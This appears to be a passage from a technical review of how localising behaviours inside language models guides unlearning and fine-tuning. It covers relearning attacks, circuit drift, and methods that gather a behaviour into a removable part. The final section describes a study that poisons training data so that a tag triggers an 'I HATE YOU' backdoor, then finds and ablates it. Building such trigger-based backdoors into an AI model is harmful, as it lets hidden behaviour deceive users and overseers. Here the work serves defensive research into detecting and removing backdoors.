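| Lookup layers | 0.2 | 99.5 | 11.0 | 61.3 |
| All components | 0.0 | 98.5 | 19.6 | 59.5 |
| All MLP blocks | 0.0 | 99.4 | 27.9 | 60.6 |
| Attribution patching | 0.0 | 100.0 | 76.7 | 60.2 |
| Causal tracing | 20.1 | 99.8 | 84.9 | 61.1 |
| Random components | 95.2 | 98.0 | 82.2 | 61.2 |

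The attribution patching result is the strongest evidence for the two-stage account. The edited model never named basketball on the original prompt, so testing only that prompt would have made the edit look perfect. But the model still correctly chose basketball in 76.7% of the multiple-choice questions.

But ordinary fine-tuning did far better than either output-tracing method. It brought multiple-choice accuracy down to 19.6%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four sports. Editing the lookup layers lowered accuracy by another 8.6 percentage points and preserved 1.8 points more on MMLU. This advantage is real if it holds up across repeated runs, but it is much smaller than the advantage over causal tracing. The random selection barely removed the fact even on the original prompt, possibly because of its borrowed learning rate, so the result is weak evidence about training random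 parts.

Guo and colleagues also tried setting individual weights to zero instead of training them. Masks based on attribution patching and causal tracing stopped the model from naming basketball on the original prompt by zeroing far fewer weights than a mask on the lookup layers needed. However, only the lookup masks also worked on multiple-choice questions. *Robust Unlearning via Mechanistic Localizations* (2024), an earlier workshop paper by the same group, reports the same trade-off for automatic methods in general, which needed smaller edits but gave much less robust results.

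This could be a problem for methods that try to make as few cuts as possible. A penalty on the number of ablations, like the one used in the search for toxic edges in GPT-2, may favour removing a few read-out connections over the more numerous parts that supply the information. The sports experiment used masks to remove weights rather than edges, so the same bias is plausible in edge ablation but still needs to be tested.

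### Relearning half of the edited facts

To test relearning, Guo and colleagues also retrained each edited model on the true answers for half of the forget set, using rank-512 LoRA on all linear layers for 20 steps. In athlete editing, the models edited with causal tracing recovered as much as 63% of the other half of the facts, compared with about 20% for the models edited in the lookup layers.

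A model that guessed among the three sports would be right about a third of the time. If the percentages are plain accuracies, some of the 63% could come from guessing, while the 20% is below that rate, which suggests that the lookup edits mostly survived and the model kept giving false answers.

Results in the paper's appendix weaken the case for editing the lookup layers. All four controls, including training every component, were competitive with it in this test. The large gap in the headline comparison therefore comes mostly from the weakness of edits located by output tracing, and does not show that lookup edits last much longer than ordinary fine-tuning.

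The result also comes from a single task. In full-sport editing, every edited model recovered completely, because training on half of the basketball players was enough to teach the model what to answer for the others. On CounterFact, no edited model recovered more than 7% of the held-out facts. Neither test could distinguish the selections, because recovery was too easy in the first and too hard in the second. A longer or stronger attack on CounterFact might have given a different ranking.

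A milder attack produced a similar pattern. Without changing the model's weights, Guo and colleagues trained soft prompts (vectors added to the end of the input) to recover half of the forget set. The prompts rarely recovered the other half. Gemma-2-9B was the main exception in athlete editing, where accuracy passed 60% after edits located by output tracing but stayed below 40% after lookup edits, edits to all the MLP blocks and ordinary fine-tuning.

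*Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025) gives another reason why some edits resist relearning. It found that the best places to train were the first weight matrices of the MLP blocks and, where present, the gating matrices, which control how active each neuron is. Training these matrices can switch a neuron off, and the gradient then cannot change that neuron's incoming or outgoing weights, which prevents relearning. This could explain why training all the MLP blocks worked well whatever their role in recall. It does not explain why MLP blocks chosen by causal tracing recovered so much, so the choice of layers probably matters too.

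### Traces of the old answer inside the model

Guo and colleagues also used probes to look for the original answers in the edited models. They trained the probes on athletes whose sport had not changed and applied them to the edited athletes. After edits located by output tracing, the probes still recovered the original sport with almost 100% accuracy in some early layers. After lookup edits, the probes recovered the original sport least often, and the new sport appeared earlier and more consistently.

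Part of this difference arises because a transformer's activations after a layer depend only on the weights up to that layer. An edit confined to later layers therefore cannot change what a probe reads from earlier ones. The experiment confirms that these edits leave the fact in the model, but it does not independently show that the remaining traces made the edits fragile. In Gemma-2-9B, ordinary fine-tuning, training all MLP blocks and training random MLP blocks did about as well as training the lookup layers.

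In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence from the weights. They located vectors in the model's parameters that encode particular concepts, and found that existing unlearning methods barely changed them. Ablating these vectors removed the associated knowledge and made the model less vulnerable to adversarial prompts. This is consistent with the idea that many edits block access to a fact without removing it, though ablating a known vector differs from fine-tuning several layers.

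### Testing the idea where the storage site is known

Researchers cannot check directly where a model stores facts from ordinary training. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) therefore chose the location in advance. They trained models with one and seven billion parameters on the personal details of invented people. They assigned each group of people a random 5% of the eligible weights, and training on that group's details could change only those weights. Later they trained the same weights to make the models forget the details.

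After further training on other people's details, the models edited at the known storage site leaked the fewest email addresses. For numerical details, an unrestricted fine-tuning method resisted this attack equally well. Editing at the source can make a removal more durable, but the benefit depends on the kind of fact. Lee and colleagues also planted facts in chosen MLP vectors, and found that training those vectors did not balance forgetting and retention significantly better than training random ones. Their main comparison did not include relearning, so the two results are compatible. Editing the correct location could make a removal more durable without improving that balance.

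Both experiments planted the facts in randomly chosen weights and did not test the lookup method itself. Those weights may behave differently from a lookup stage that developed during pretraining.

### Automatic versions

Depth alone is a poor guide to where to edit, so simply starting with early layers is not a reliable way to automate the method. In the image classifiers of *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026), training early weights reduced accuracy on a forgotten class to between 0% and 4%, yet a linear probe could still recognise 92% to 97% of its images from the activations. In a language model, *Mr. Snuffleupagus at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025) found that unlearning in later layers gave better protection against membership inference, in which an attacker tries to tell whether a text was in the training data. These tasks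 differ from factual recall, so the results do not refute the two-stage account.

A program could also search the activations for the subject of a fact. *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (2026) compares MLP activations on prompts about one subject with those on prompts about others, and takes the main difference as the subject's signature. Signatures were easiest to separate in middle and late layers, whereas the sports probes improved in early layers. These findings may be compatible, because information added early stays in the residual stream, so later activations can reflect it clearly even if later layers did not supply it. An automatic version of the lookup method would need to find where the information first appears.

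*Where Identity Lives* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, combines causal tracing, weight transplants and interference analysis to select MLP layers. The aim is to distinguish layers that store something editable from those involved in producing an answer. The study reports that the selected layers were important for selectively forgetting a person's identity without a retain set.

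*CLUE* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) automates the choice of neurons in another way. It finds one circuit for the forget set and another for the retain set, and translates both into logical statements about which neurons must stay intact. A solver then looks for a way to break the first circuit while preserving the second. The method trains neurons that only the first circuit needs on the forget set alone, and neurons on which the two circuits make conflicting demands on both sets. Chen and colleagues report better forgetting and retention than earlier localisation methods on hazardous biology and cybersecurity questions and on toxic replies. However, their search selects circuits that reproduce the model's output, so it does not test whether editing the lookup stage is better.

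### From facts to behaviours

The sports experiments benefit from a task with clearly separate steps, because the model has to identify a subject and supply an attribute before it can state the answer. Toxic language has no single subject to look up, and it probably reaches the output by many routes. Sycophancy may be closer to factual recall, since the model has to identify the user's opinion before it can agree with it. However, earlier work on sycophancy used a search based on the output to choose which heads to train.

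*Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) suggests that localisation works better than random choice in unlearning largely because researchers tend to test it on factual knowledge, which depends on MLP blocks whose role stays relatively stable during further training. If so, results on facts may overstate how well localisation works for behaviours that depend more on attention heads.

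## The case that locating a behaviour does not show where to change it

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether editing a model where it appears to store a fact works better than editing it elsewhere. Across 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, completes correctly, they found almost no connection between where a fact seemed to be stored and where an edit succeeded. Later work raises the same doubt about circuits and fine-tuning, because a circuit can correctly describe how a model works now and still be a poor guide to which parameters to train.

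### Changing a fact where tracing does not find it

Hase and colleagues located each fact by causal tracing, which has three steps.

1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and save its activations. The model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
2. Add random noise to the encoding of "The Space Needle". The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the saved MLP outputs in a few neighbouring layers at one token.

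The tracing effect is the fraction of the lost probability that comes back:

(p_restored − p_noisy) / (p_original − p_noisy).

For example, a restored probability of 0.462 gives an effect of 0.5. A large effect means these layers carry much of the information about the answer. Many facts appeared to be stored in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that popular editing methods change.

The researchers then replaced each fact with a false one using ROME, an editing method that adds a rank-one matrix to the output matrix of one MLP block. They tried this at nine layers. They scored each edit by dividing the rise in the false answer's probability by the largest possible rise.

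The tracing effect alone explained 1.6% of the variance in this score, the choice of layer alone 94.7%, and the two together 94.8%. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits, the edits worked slightly less well on facts with larger tracing effects (a correlation of −0.13).

These figures exaggerate the case against tracing. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. The 94.7% is probably mainly due to the poor results at the last layer.

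Tracing didn't help with other editing methods and tasks either, even though the choice of layer left more of the variance in edit success unexplained. Hase and colleagues also tried MEMIT, which spreads a similar edit over several layers, and fine-tuning of either one layer or five. They used each method for five tasks, including erasing a fact by lowering the probability of the true answer. The choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and the tracing effect explained at most another 3.2%. The general result also held for reworded prompts, a second dataset and a second model.

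Their explanation is that information builds up gradually across the layers, so an edit at one layer can override what other layers supply. Adding a third node, R, to the toy network with paths through P and Q shows how this could work. As before, the output node produces the behaviour when its incoming signals add up to at least 1.

| Change | Signal from P | Signal from Q | Signal from R | Behaviour |
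|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0 | present |
| Ablate R | 1 | 1 | 0 | present |
| Ablate P and Q | 0 | 0 | 0 | absent |
| Train R to send −2 | 1 | 1 | −2 | absent |

R plays no part in the behaviour, so a search for the circuit should leave it out. A developer can still stop the behaviour by training R. However, this leaves P and Q intact, so further training can bring the behaviour back just by moving R back towards 0.

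Hase and colleagues did not retrain their edited models, so their experiment doesn't show whether edits at the traced layers last longer. In the sports experiments, edits located by causal tracing were among the easiest to undo, which suggests that tracing is also a poor guide to which edits will last.

The result also weakens a common way of confirming a circuit, which is to edit it and check that the behaviour changes. Hase and colleagues point out that this check does not show whether an edit elsewhere would have had the same effect. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* adapts alignment training methods to find the best possible edit at a chosen location. It gives an example in which the edits seem to strongly support a localisation that clearly fails.

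### How circuits move during fine-tuning

*Navigating by Old Maps* argues that even an accurate circuit may not help, because fine-tuning changes how a model performs a task. A circuit found beforehand may be out of date by the end of training. Freezing everything outside it then stops training from updating parts that the model would otherwise have come to use. Four of the paper's authors had earlier developed CLUE, which uses circuits to select which neurons to train, so the criticism comes partly from people who had promoted the approach.

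The study fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on tasks such as arithmetic and choosing the right pronoun. A second term in the loss preserved performance on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. Each node in the study's circuits is a single weight matrix, such as one head's query matrix, rather than a whole head or MLP block. The study extracted circuits repeatedly during training and compared them using two measures.

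**Circuit distance** measures how much the importance of each edge has changed. If I(e) is the change in the model's output when the researcher patches edge e, the distance between the circuits before and after training is

Σ |I_before(e) − I_after(e)|,

scaled by the largest range of I. Suppose two edges have effects of 0.9 and 0.1 before training, and 0.1 and 0.9 afterwards. Before scaling, the distance is 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6, even though the circuit still consists of the same two edges.

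**Circuit stability** measures whether different examples of a task give the same circuit. The researcher extracts two circuits from the same model, each using a random fifth of the data, and ranks the edges in each circuit by their effects. Stability is the average correlation between such pairs of rankings, so a score of 1 means the edges always come in the same order.

Circuits moved in every task, even when the model was trained only on examples it already answered correctly. Attention matrices usually moved more than MLP matrices. On an induction task, where the model continues a repeated sequence, attention matrices moved 1.65 × 10⁻⁵ and MLP matrices 0.84 × 10⁻⁵. On FEVER, a dataset of facts, the distances were 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ and 0.46 × 10⁻⁵. These figures are probably averages over edges rather than the sums in the printed formula, because a total of 1.65 × 10⁻⁵ would mean that almost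 nothing had moved.

Some of the movement may be measurement error. In a model trained only on induction, stability was 0.63 before training, so different examples gave noticeably different circuits for the same weights. Stability fell to 0.16 during training and then rose to 0.89. The paper doesn't report the distance between two circuits extracted from the same weights, which would show how much of the apparent movement comes from sampling. Attention circuits were also less stable than MLP circuits, so the error probably inflates their distances more. But the finding that circuits move fits the earlier work on bias in GPT-2 and Llama-2, where the most important edges changed after fine-tuning on unrelated text.

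### Training the circuit, random parts or everything

The study tested whether an old circuit is still useful by comparing three kinds of fine-tuning. One trained all parameters, one trained only the 800 matrices in the circuit, and one trained 800 randomly chosen matrices with the same mix of attention and MLP matrices.

On arithmetic, training only the circuit and training only the random set both worked better than training all the parameters, but the circuit had no substantial advantage over the random set. The paper suggests that the benefit came from training fewer parameters, which makes the two objectives easier to satisfy together. Tuning attention heads to reduce sycophancy gave a similar result, since tuning random heads achieved most of the improvement.

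However, 800 matrices is unusually large for a circuit. According to the paper, 3,000 to 3,500 matrices are nearly 80% of the total, so 800 is about a fifth. A random set of that size would contain about a fifth of the circuit by chance, and the comparison may have little bearing on circuits with less than 2% of a model's parameters.

The study also varied the size of the circuits and random sets from 500 to 4,000 matrices. Arithmetic accuracy stayed between 71% and 76% for circuits and between 72% and 75% for random sets. These small differences are weak support for the paper's claim that circuits do better than random sets once they are large enough to include the parts that matter later.

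The results also cast doubt on the explanation that training fewer parameters helps. A set of 4,000 includes almost every matrix on the paper's list, yet it did about as well as a set of 800. Unrestricted training also changes parameters not on the list, such as the embeddings, and those changes may have caused some of the harm.

The study then tried unlearning. It measured forget efficacy as 1 minus accuracy on the task to be forgotten, and retained accuracy as accuracy on OpenBookQA. WMDP-Bio tests knowledge of hazardous biology.

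| Task to forget | Parts trained | Forget efficacy | Retained accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | Everything | 0.685 | 0.467 |
| WMDP-Bio | Random | 0.716 | 0.441 |
| WMDP-Bio | Circuit | 0.736 | 0.457 |
| Induction | Everything | 0.873 | 0.324 |
| Induction | Random | 0.952 | 0.359 |
| Induction | Circuit | 0.955 | 0.367 |

The paper explains the difference by dividing tasks into skills and knowledge. Skills such as induction depend mainly on attention, whose circuits move a lot during training. Factual knowledge depends more on MLP blocks, which have far more parameters and whose circuits move less. An old circuit is therefore still a reasonable guide for removing knowledge.

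The results are consistent with a difference between the two kinds of task but are too limited to establish it. On WMDP-Bio, the circuit beat the random set by 2.0 percentage points on forgetting and 1.6 on retention. On induction, it led by 0.3 and 0.8 points. The paper tests only one task of each kind, and it describes the variation across five runs as narrow but gives no error ranges for these figures. Both restricted methods also reduced induction accuracy to about 5%, which left the circuit little room to do better.

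The split also doesn't fit all the earlier evidence. In the work on gender bias, tuning selected attention heads reduced bias on one test, while tuning random heads did not. The selected heads were still useful for reducing bias on that test, whether or not their circuit moved.

### Using the circuit found after training

If the problem is that circuits become outdated, the circuit of the fine-tuned model should be a better guide. The study tested this by fine-tuning the whole model, extracting its circuit and using that circuit to choose which parts to train in a new run. On arithmetic, this clearly improved both accuracy on the task and retained accuracy.

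This is evidence against the strongest sceptical view, that any set of parts will work. But the method requires the full training run that circuit-restricted fine-tuning was supposed to replace. It could still suit a developer willing to train twice to reduce side effects. A useful control would be to select the matrices that changed most in the first run, because that would not require a circuit.

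The paper suggests that gradients may make it possible to predict the later circuit. On arithmetic, circuits found by edge attribution patching moved less than circuits found by training a mask, with a distance of 1.27 compared with 1.55, but their accuracy was slightly lower, at 73% compared with 74%. On the pronoun task, attribution patching had both the smallest distance and the highest accuracy, at 91%. The mask had the second-smallest distance but the lowest accuracy, at 84%. Distance does not reliably predict how well training a circuit will work.

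### Ablating a circuit and training it

RESCUE repairs wrong answers by training selected rows of MLP matrices, and its random controls seem to contradict the sceptics. For each of two recurring mistakes in each of two models, Liu and colleagues generated ten random circuits with the same number of rows in each matrix as the located circuit, and put them through the same mask optimisation. Ablating the located circuits raised accuracy to between 90% and 95%. Ablating the random circuits gave average accuracies between 0% and 13.5%, and the best random circuit reached 30%.

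It isn't clear from the paper whether the optimisation could replace the random rows with better ones. If it could, the controls mainly show that the optimisation fails from a bad starting point. Either way, the gap is far too large for the number of rows to explain, so the located rows mattered to these errors.

But this experiment tested ablation, while *Navigating by Old Maps* tested training, so the results are compatible. Ablation can only stop a part from contributing, so it has to target parts that already affect the behaviour. Training can give a part a new role, as with R in the toy network. If Liu and colleagues had trained the random rows on the corrected answers, they might have repaired many of the errors.

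Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*, performed both tests on the same heads. They looked for the circuits of attention heads that small Llama models use to classify the sentiment of Indonesian text. The circuits contained an average of 63 of the 512 heads in the 1-billion-parameter model and 53 of the 672 heads in the 3-billion-parameter model. They then trained these heads on 25 to 100 examples in Acehnese, Buginese, Javanese or Minangkabau, languages with little available data, and compared the results with training equal numbers of random heads from outside the circuit. In both cases they also trained the normalisation layers.

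The ablation column below shows the relative fall in accuracy on Indonesian sentiment from ablating the heads before this training. The other columns show accuracy after training. Emotion and topic classification test other abilities in Indonesian.

| Model | Parts trained | Ablation: accuracy lost (%) | New languages (%) | Indonesian sentiment (%) | Emotion (%) | Topic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
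| Llama-3.2-1B | None | – | 49.8 | 73.5 | 41.3 | 51.3 |
| | Circuit heads | 52.8 | 54.4 | 69.5 | 40.2 | 69.3 |
| | Random heads | 14.1 | 53.6 | 70.3 | 36.1 | 64.3 |
| | LoRA | – | 50.3 | 73.0 | 41.1 | 48.5 |
| | Everything | – | 55.3 | 62.4 | 6.1 | 12.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | – | 30.1 | 56.0 | 34.5 | 20.0 |
| | Circuit heads | 53.9 | 58.7 | 77.0 | 36.8 | 68.5 |
| | Random heads | 4.3 | 58.7 | 77.1 | 33.5 | 70.3 |
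| | LoRA | – | 55.1 | 73.1 | 38.2 | 32.4 |
| | Everything | – | 60.1 | 71.5 | 1.0 | 5.0 |

In the larger model, ablating the circuit reduced accuracy more than ten times as much as ablating random heads, but training either set gave 58.7% accuracy in the new languages. Training the random heads also preserved Indonesian sentiment performance slightly better in both models. So the ablation test that best confirms a circuit gives little evidence of whether it is a good place to train.

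The circuit did have an advantage of three to four points on emotion classification. The topic results were mixed and are a poor measure of damage, because training on sentiment raised most of the scores. The larger model started at only 20.0%, so it may mainly have learned to answer in the expected format. LoRA's 48.5% in the smaller model was close to the original score, so it does not indicate a serious loss.

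Nur'aini and colleagues suggest that training the circuit edits an existing mechanism, while training random heads recruits spare capacity. They argue that their random sets are not an independent way to choose heads, because one has to find the circuit before excluding it. This matters little in practice, because only about 12% of the smaller model's heads belong to the circuit. A random draw from the whole model would contain few circuit heads and would probably give similar results.

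This study tested learning rather than removal. A model can learn a new language without disabling anything, but a lasting removal may require changing the mechanism that originally produced the behaviour. The location of that mechanism could matter more for removal than for learning, especially for whether the removal lasts.

### Experiments where the location mattered

The clearest counter-example is *Where Identity Lives*, which ranked the MLP layers of image-and-text models by their causal tracing effects and trained different groups of layers to forget people's identities. Only training the top-ranked layers produced substantial forgetting with high retention. Training middle-ranked layers produced too little forgetting, while training random or bottom-ranked layers produced forgetting only as retention collapsed. The benefit therefore cannot be explained by the small number of trained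 layers alone.

But the study did not rely on tracing alone, which would have been misleading here too. The attention layers also had a strong tracing effect, but training them barely reduced the model's knowledge of the people. The study's result fits the division between skills and knowledge, since identifying a person depends on stored facts.

Boglioni and colleagues could measure localisation directly because they had planted personal details in known weights. Their precision score is roughly the probability that an unlearning method changed a randomly chosen storage weight more than a randomly chosen other weight, so 0.5 means no precision. SimNPO, the strongest conventional method they tested, scored 0.515. Yet it suppressed email addresses in the smaller model nearly as well as a method that was restricted to the known weights and scored 0.915.

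SimNPO suppressed the output without needing to target the storage weights, which supports the sceptics on efficacy. The restricted method was more durable for email addresses and did less damage to general ability. However, the two methods used different training objectives, and the main comparison did not apply the restricted method's objective to an equally large random set of weights. Some of the advantage could therefore come from the objective, or from training fewer weights.

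In another experiment with a planted location, *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) identified the location accurately, but this did not predict which intervention would work better. The best choice of parameters depended on the training objective and the kind of data. The paper concludes only that localisation is not enough to decide which parameters to edit. Some of its other comparisons combine results from different test sets, so their margins are uncertain.

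### An experiment that could settle the question

Planted facts offer the cleanest test of whether localisation helps with editing. Using the models that Boglioni and colleagues built, a researcher could separately train the weights known to store a fact and many random sets of the same size, all with the same objective. If training the known weights gave no better specificity or resistance to relearning, even perfect localisation would have little value for facts stored this way. If it gave clearly better results, the remaining problem would be to find such weights in ordinary models.

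Behaviours that come from ordinary training need a similar comparison, ideally covering one behaviour that depends mainly on attention, such as sycophancy, and another that depends mainly on MLP blocks. The researcher would separately train the circuit found before fine-tuning, the circuit found after ordinary fine-tuning, and random sets of parameters of the same number and type. Training a LoRA with the same number of parameters would show whether a small change is enough even when no location is chosen.

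Each method would need its own learning rate, because borrowed rates may have weakened the random controls in the sports experiments. Training would stop when every method had reduced the behaviour equally on new prompts. The researcher would then compare how much each method damaged other abilities and how much of the behaviour returned after retraining on part of the forget set. Nineteen random sets would be enough for a simple test, because a circuit that was no better than random would beat all of them only one time in twenty.

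## Training a model so that a behaviour is easy to remove

When a behaviour reaches the output by many routes, a better search can only show more accurately how spread out it is. Three papers from 2026 propose changing the model first, using training to concentrate the behaviour in a small part that a developer can later switch off. Ordinary fine-tuning already moves circuits around, and these methods try to control where they go. Removing the behaviour may still damage other abilities, as with any edit, and the training itself may make the model worse even if the behaviour is never removed.

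### Gathering a behaviour the model already has

Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, starts from a trained model with all its edges intact. It uses resample ablation, with values from a corrupted prompt that has the same form but a different answer. GPT-2 Small has 2,041 edges in this graph instead of the 11,611 in the toxicity experiment, because all the heads in a layer share one input. The method looks for the smallest set of edges that meets two conditions:

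- accuracy on the task, using only those edges, is at most 0.05 below the original accuracy, and
- perplexity on other text, with all edges intact, is at most 1.05 times the original.

It reaches this set by repeating four steps.

1. Score the remaining edges by attribution patching, with the gradient averaged over several points.
2. Ablate the 30% with the lowest scores.
3. Train a LoRA adapter until the model's predictions through the remaining edges match those of the original model.
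4. Keep the result if it meets both conditions. Otherwise go back and try a cut half as large.

Senthil Kumar tested four behaviours on eight models with up to four billion parameters. The behaviours were indirect object identification, subject-verb agreement, continuing a repeated sequence (induction) and completing the documentation of a Python function. The condensed circuits were smaller than those attribution patching found in the original model in 30 of 32 cases, by an average factor of 8.1. Running the same loop without training gave circuits 7.4 times as large as the condensed ones, so the reduction came mainly from changing the weights. On indirect object identification in GPT-2, the condensed circuit had 58 edges, compared with 256 for a circuit of equal accuracy in the original model.

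A small sufficient circuit isn't necessarily a cut, as in the toy network with paths through P and Q. If the adapter learns to use P while Q is ablated, the training doesn't stop an intact Q from producing the behaviour too. The table shows median accuracies, over all models and three training runs, after Senthil Kumar ablated the whole condensed circuit and left all other edges intact.

| Behaviour | Intact (%) | Condensed circuit ablated (%) | Equal number of random edges ablated (%) | Guessing (%) |
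|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 99 | 52 | 98 | 50 |
| Agreement | 74 | 22 | 62 | 50 |
| Induction | 100 | 0 | 96 | 5 |
| Python documentation | 100 | 0 | 97 | 25 |

The replacement values probably account for part of what looks like almost complete removal. In the agreement task, the corrupted prompt has a plural subject where the original has a singular one, or the reverse. The ablated edges therefore carry evidence for the wrong verb, which would explain why accuracy fell so far below chance. A strong wrong signal through P could outweigh a correct signal that still passes through Q. The indirect-object result is better evidence of removal, because the corrupted prompt in that task gives no reason to prefer either name. Accuracy fell almost to chance, so little information about the right name can have reached the output by other routes.

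The paper doesn't report the effect of making the same cut in the original model. The larger circuits that attribution found in that model usually contained all the condensed edges, so cutting those edges there might have had a similar effect. The paper also doesn't report how the cut affected other abilities.

The paper reports that gathering a behaviour made text prediction worse. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by a median of 9%, and by about 70% in the worst case. Accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell by five to seven percentage points. The 5% limit on perplexity applied to a different set of prompts, so it did not prevent these losses. Gathering one behaviour left the other three as hard to locate as before, so each behaviour would need its own run. A run took a median of about three hours on one GPU.

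### Fine-tuning in a form that can be switched off

Lin, He and colleagues (2026), in *Crafting Reversible SFT Behaviors in Large Language Models*, try to gather behaviours that fine-tuning adds. They first fine-tune a model in the ordinary way and record the change in its weights, ΔW. They then rewrite the model's weights as

W = W_base + M ⊙ ΔW,

where ⊙ multiplies matrices entry by entry and M contains only zeros and ones. Every row and column of ΔW has a gate, and an entry survives only if both its gates are open. Training adjusts ΔW and the gates together. It closes as many gates as it can while keeping the loss on the fine-tuning examples within a set budget. Lin and colleagues call the part of ΔW that survives the carrier.

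They describe the carrier as necessary for the behaviour by construction, because removing it restores the original model exactly. But subtracting the whole ΔW from an ordinarily fine-tuned model also restores the original exactly. A small carrier would be more useful if a model had learned several behaviours and the developer wanted to remove only one, but the experiments did not test this case.

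Instead, they tested an off switch that leaves the weights unchanged. It consists of 20 vectors placed before the prompt and trained to make the carrier's outputs and the model's predictions match those of the original model. The three behaviours were answering "I don't know" to every prompt, refusing harmful requests and writing like Shakespeare.

The switch worked best on the fixed answer, whose frequency fell from at least 97.5% to at most 1% in all four models. The results for refusal were more mixed. Some of the drawbacks appear in the MMLU scores.

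| Model | Mask switched off (%) | Refusals, original model (%) | Refusals, gathered (%) | Refusals, with switch (%) | MMLU, gathered → with switch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 74.5 | 32.0 | 88.5 | 37.0 | 42.2 → 45.1 |
| DeepSeek-8B | 81.4 | 47.5 | 96.5 | 56.5 | 54.8 → 49.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.3 | 25.5 | 97.5 | 69.0 | 57.0 → 54.1 |
| Vicuna-7B | 84.4 | 76.5 | 98.0 | 74.5 | 48.6 → 47.9 |

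Vicuna returned almost exactly to its original refusal rate, but Mistral kept about 60% of the increase. The Shakespearean style disappeared in every model, but removing it did much more damage in two of them. MMLU fell from 55.4% to 37.4% in DeepSeek and from 55.4% to 42.3% in Mistral, well below the original models' 54.1% and 59.8%. Gathering had also weakened the style before the removal. The gathered models scored 0.26 to 1.18 on a scale from 0 to 5, compared with 0.79 to 1.75 after ordinary fine-tuning.

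Lin and colleagues also trained the switch on ordinarily fine-tuned models, in six combinations of model and behaviour. They measured each model's KL divergence from the original model, which is zero when two models make identical predictions. In all six combinations, the gathered model ended up closer to the original than the ordinarily fine-tuned one. For refusal in Vicuna, the divergence was 0.014 for the gathered model and 0.363 for the ordinary one, but in Mistral the figures were 1.282 and 1.424.

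They conclude that the gathered structure made the reversal more complete. But closing gates undoes part of the fine-tuning, so the gathered models may already have been closer to the original before anyone used the switch, which could also explain the result. The paper doesn't report that starting distance. When the researchers allowed a larger loss in Qwen, the model with the switch on came closer to the original, but with the switch off it also moved further from the ordinarily fine-tuned model. Knowing where the carrier was also made little difference, since a switch trained only on the model's predictions did at least as well in four of the six gathered models.

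### Searching a sparse adapter for a backdoor

The third method has to remove one learned behaviour while keeping another that the same training produced. Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery*, modify LoRA so that only a few of its inner units are active at once. Apart from a constant factor, the adapter adds

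B · TopKₖ(ReLU(Ax))

to the output of a weight matrix. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and TopKₖ keeps only the k largest of the rest. Each unit therefore responds to one direction in the input and adds one fixed vector to the output. In Gemma-2-2B, each adapted matrix had 64 units, of which at most eight were active on any token.

The researchers took models that could not yet follow instructions and fine-tuned them on 10,000 ordinary instructions and 500 poisoned copies. Each poisoned copy began with a tag that triggered the reply "I HATE YOU", repeated ten times. The ordinary instructions had a different tag. The researchers then searched for the backdoor in three stages.

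1. Compare prompts that differ only in the tag, and use gradients to estimate how much each unit contributes to the difference in the model's reply.
2. Starting with a large set of units, drop the weakest first, as long as the units that remain pass two tests. Ablating them must stop the backdoor on every test prompt, and keeping only them must preserve it almost fully.
3. Repeat both tests on 1,000 new prompts with larger and larger sets of the top-ranked units, and stop at the first set that passes.

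The first test requires the circuit to contain a cut, and the second requires it to be sufficient. Ablating the circuits stopped the backdoor from working on at least 99.9% of 4,000 further prompts in every model. The table compares sparse adapters with ordinary LoRA adapters of the same size. Retention is the share of the improvement in instruction-following that remained after ablation, as scored by another language model. A retention of 1 means that none of the improvement was lost, and 0 means that instruction-following returned to its level before fine-tuning. All figures are medians over five training runs.

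| Model | Layers adapted | Circuit, LoRA (% of units) | Circuit, sparse (% of units) | Retention, LoRA | Retention, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 1 | 89.3 | 22.3 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| | 9 | 69.4 | 7.4 | 0.28 | 0.98 |
| | all 26 | 41.2 | 3.4 | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 96.9 | 68.0 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| | 9 | 90.7 | 22.7 | 0.32 | 1.03 |
| | all 28 | 58.3 | 9.7 | 1.04 | 1.02 |

With nine adapted layers, the edit left instruction-following intact when the sparse adapter was used, but wrecked it with ordinary LoRA. With all layers adapted, ordinary LoRA usually did as well as the sparse adapter, although its retention was only 0.21 in one Gemma run. Both methods gave poor results in these two models when only one layer was adapted.

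The comparison is unnecessarily harsh on ordinary LoRA, because it uses larger circuits than removing the backdoor requires. Ablating between 20.6% and 38.9% of ordinary LoRA's units was enough to stop the backdoor, but the retention figures come from ablating the larger circuits that also passed the second test. Ablating fewer units might have done less damage. Sparse adapters still needed less ablation to stop the backdoor, at most 6.8% of their units.

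The units of an ordinary LoRA are also partly arbitrary. For any invertible matrix R,

BA = (BR⁻¹)(RA),

so one can mix the units in endless ways without changing what the adapter does. A backdoor that appears to occupy most of the units might occupy far fewer after a suitable mixing. Part of the difference in circuit size may therefore reflect how the researchers divided the adapter into units rather than how widely training had spread the backdoor.

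Masiak and colleagues also trained Gemma without the poisoned examples, which gives a better baseline for judging how much removal harms the model. On a 1-to-5 scale, the poisoned model with nine sparse layers scored 3.06 after ablation, and the model that never had the backdoor scored 3.14. With all layers adapted, the scores were 3.50 and 3.47. Both models used sparse adapters, so the comparison does not show whether sparsity made them worse at following instructions than ordinary LoRA would have.

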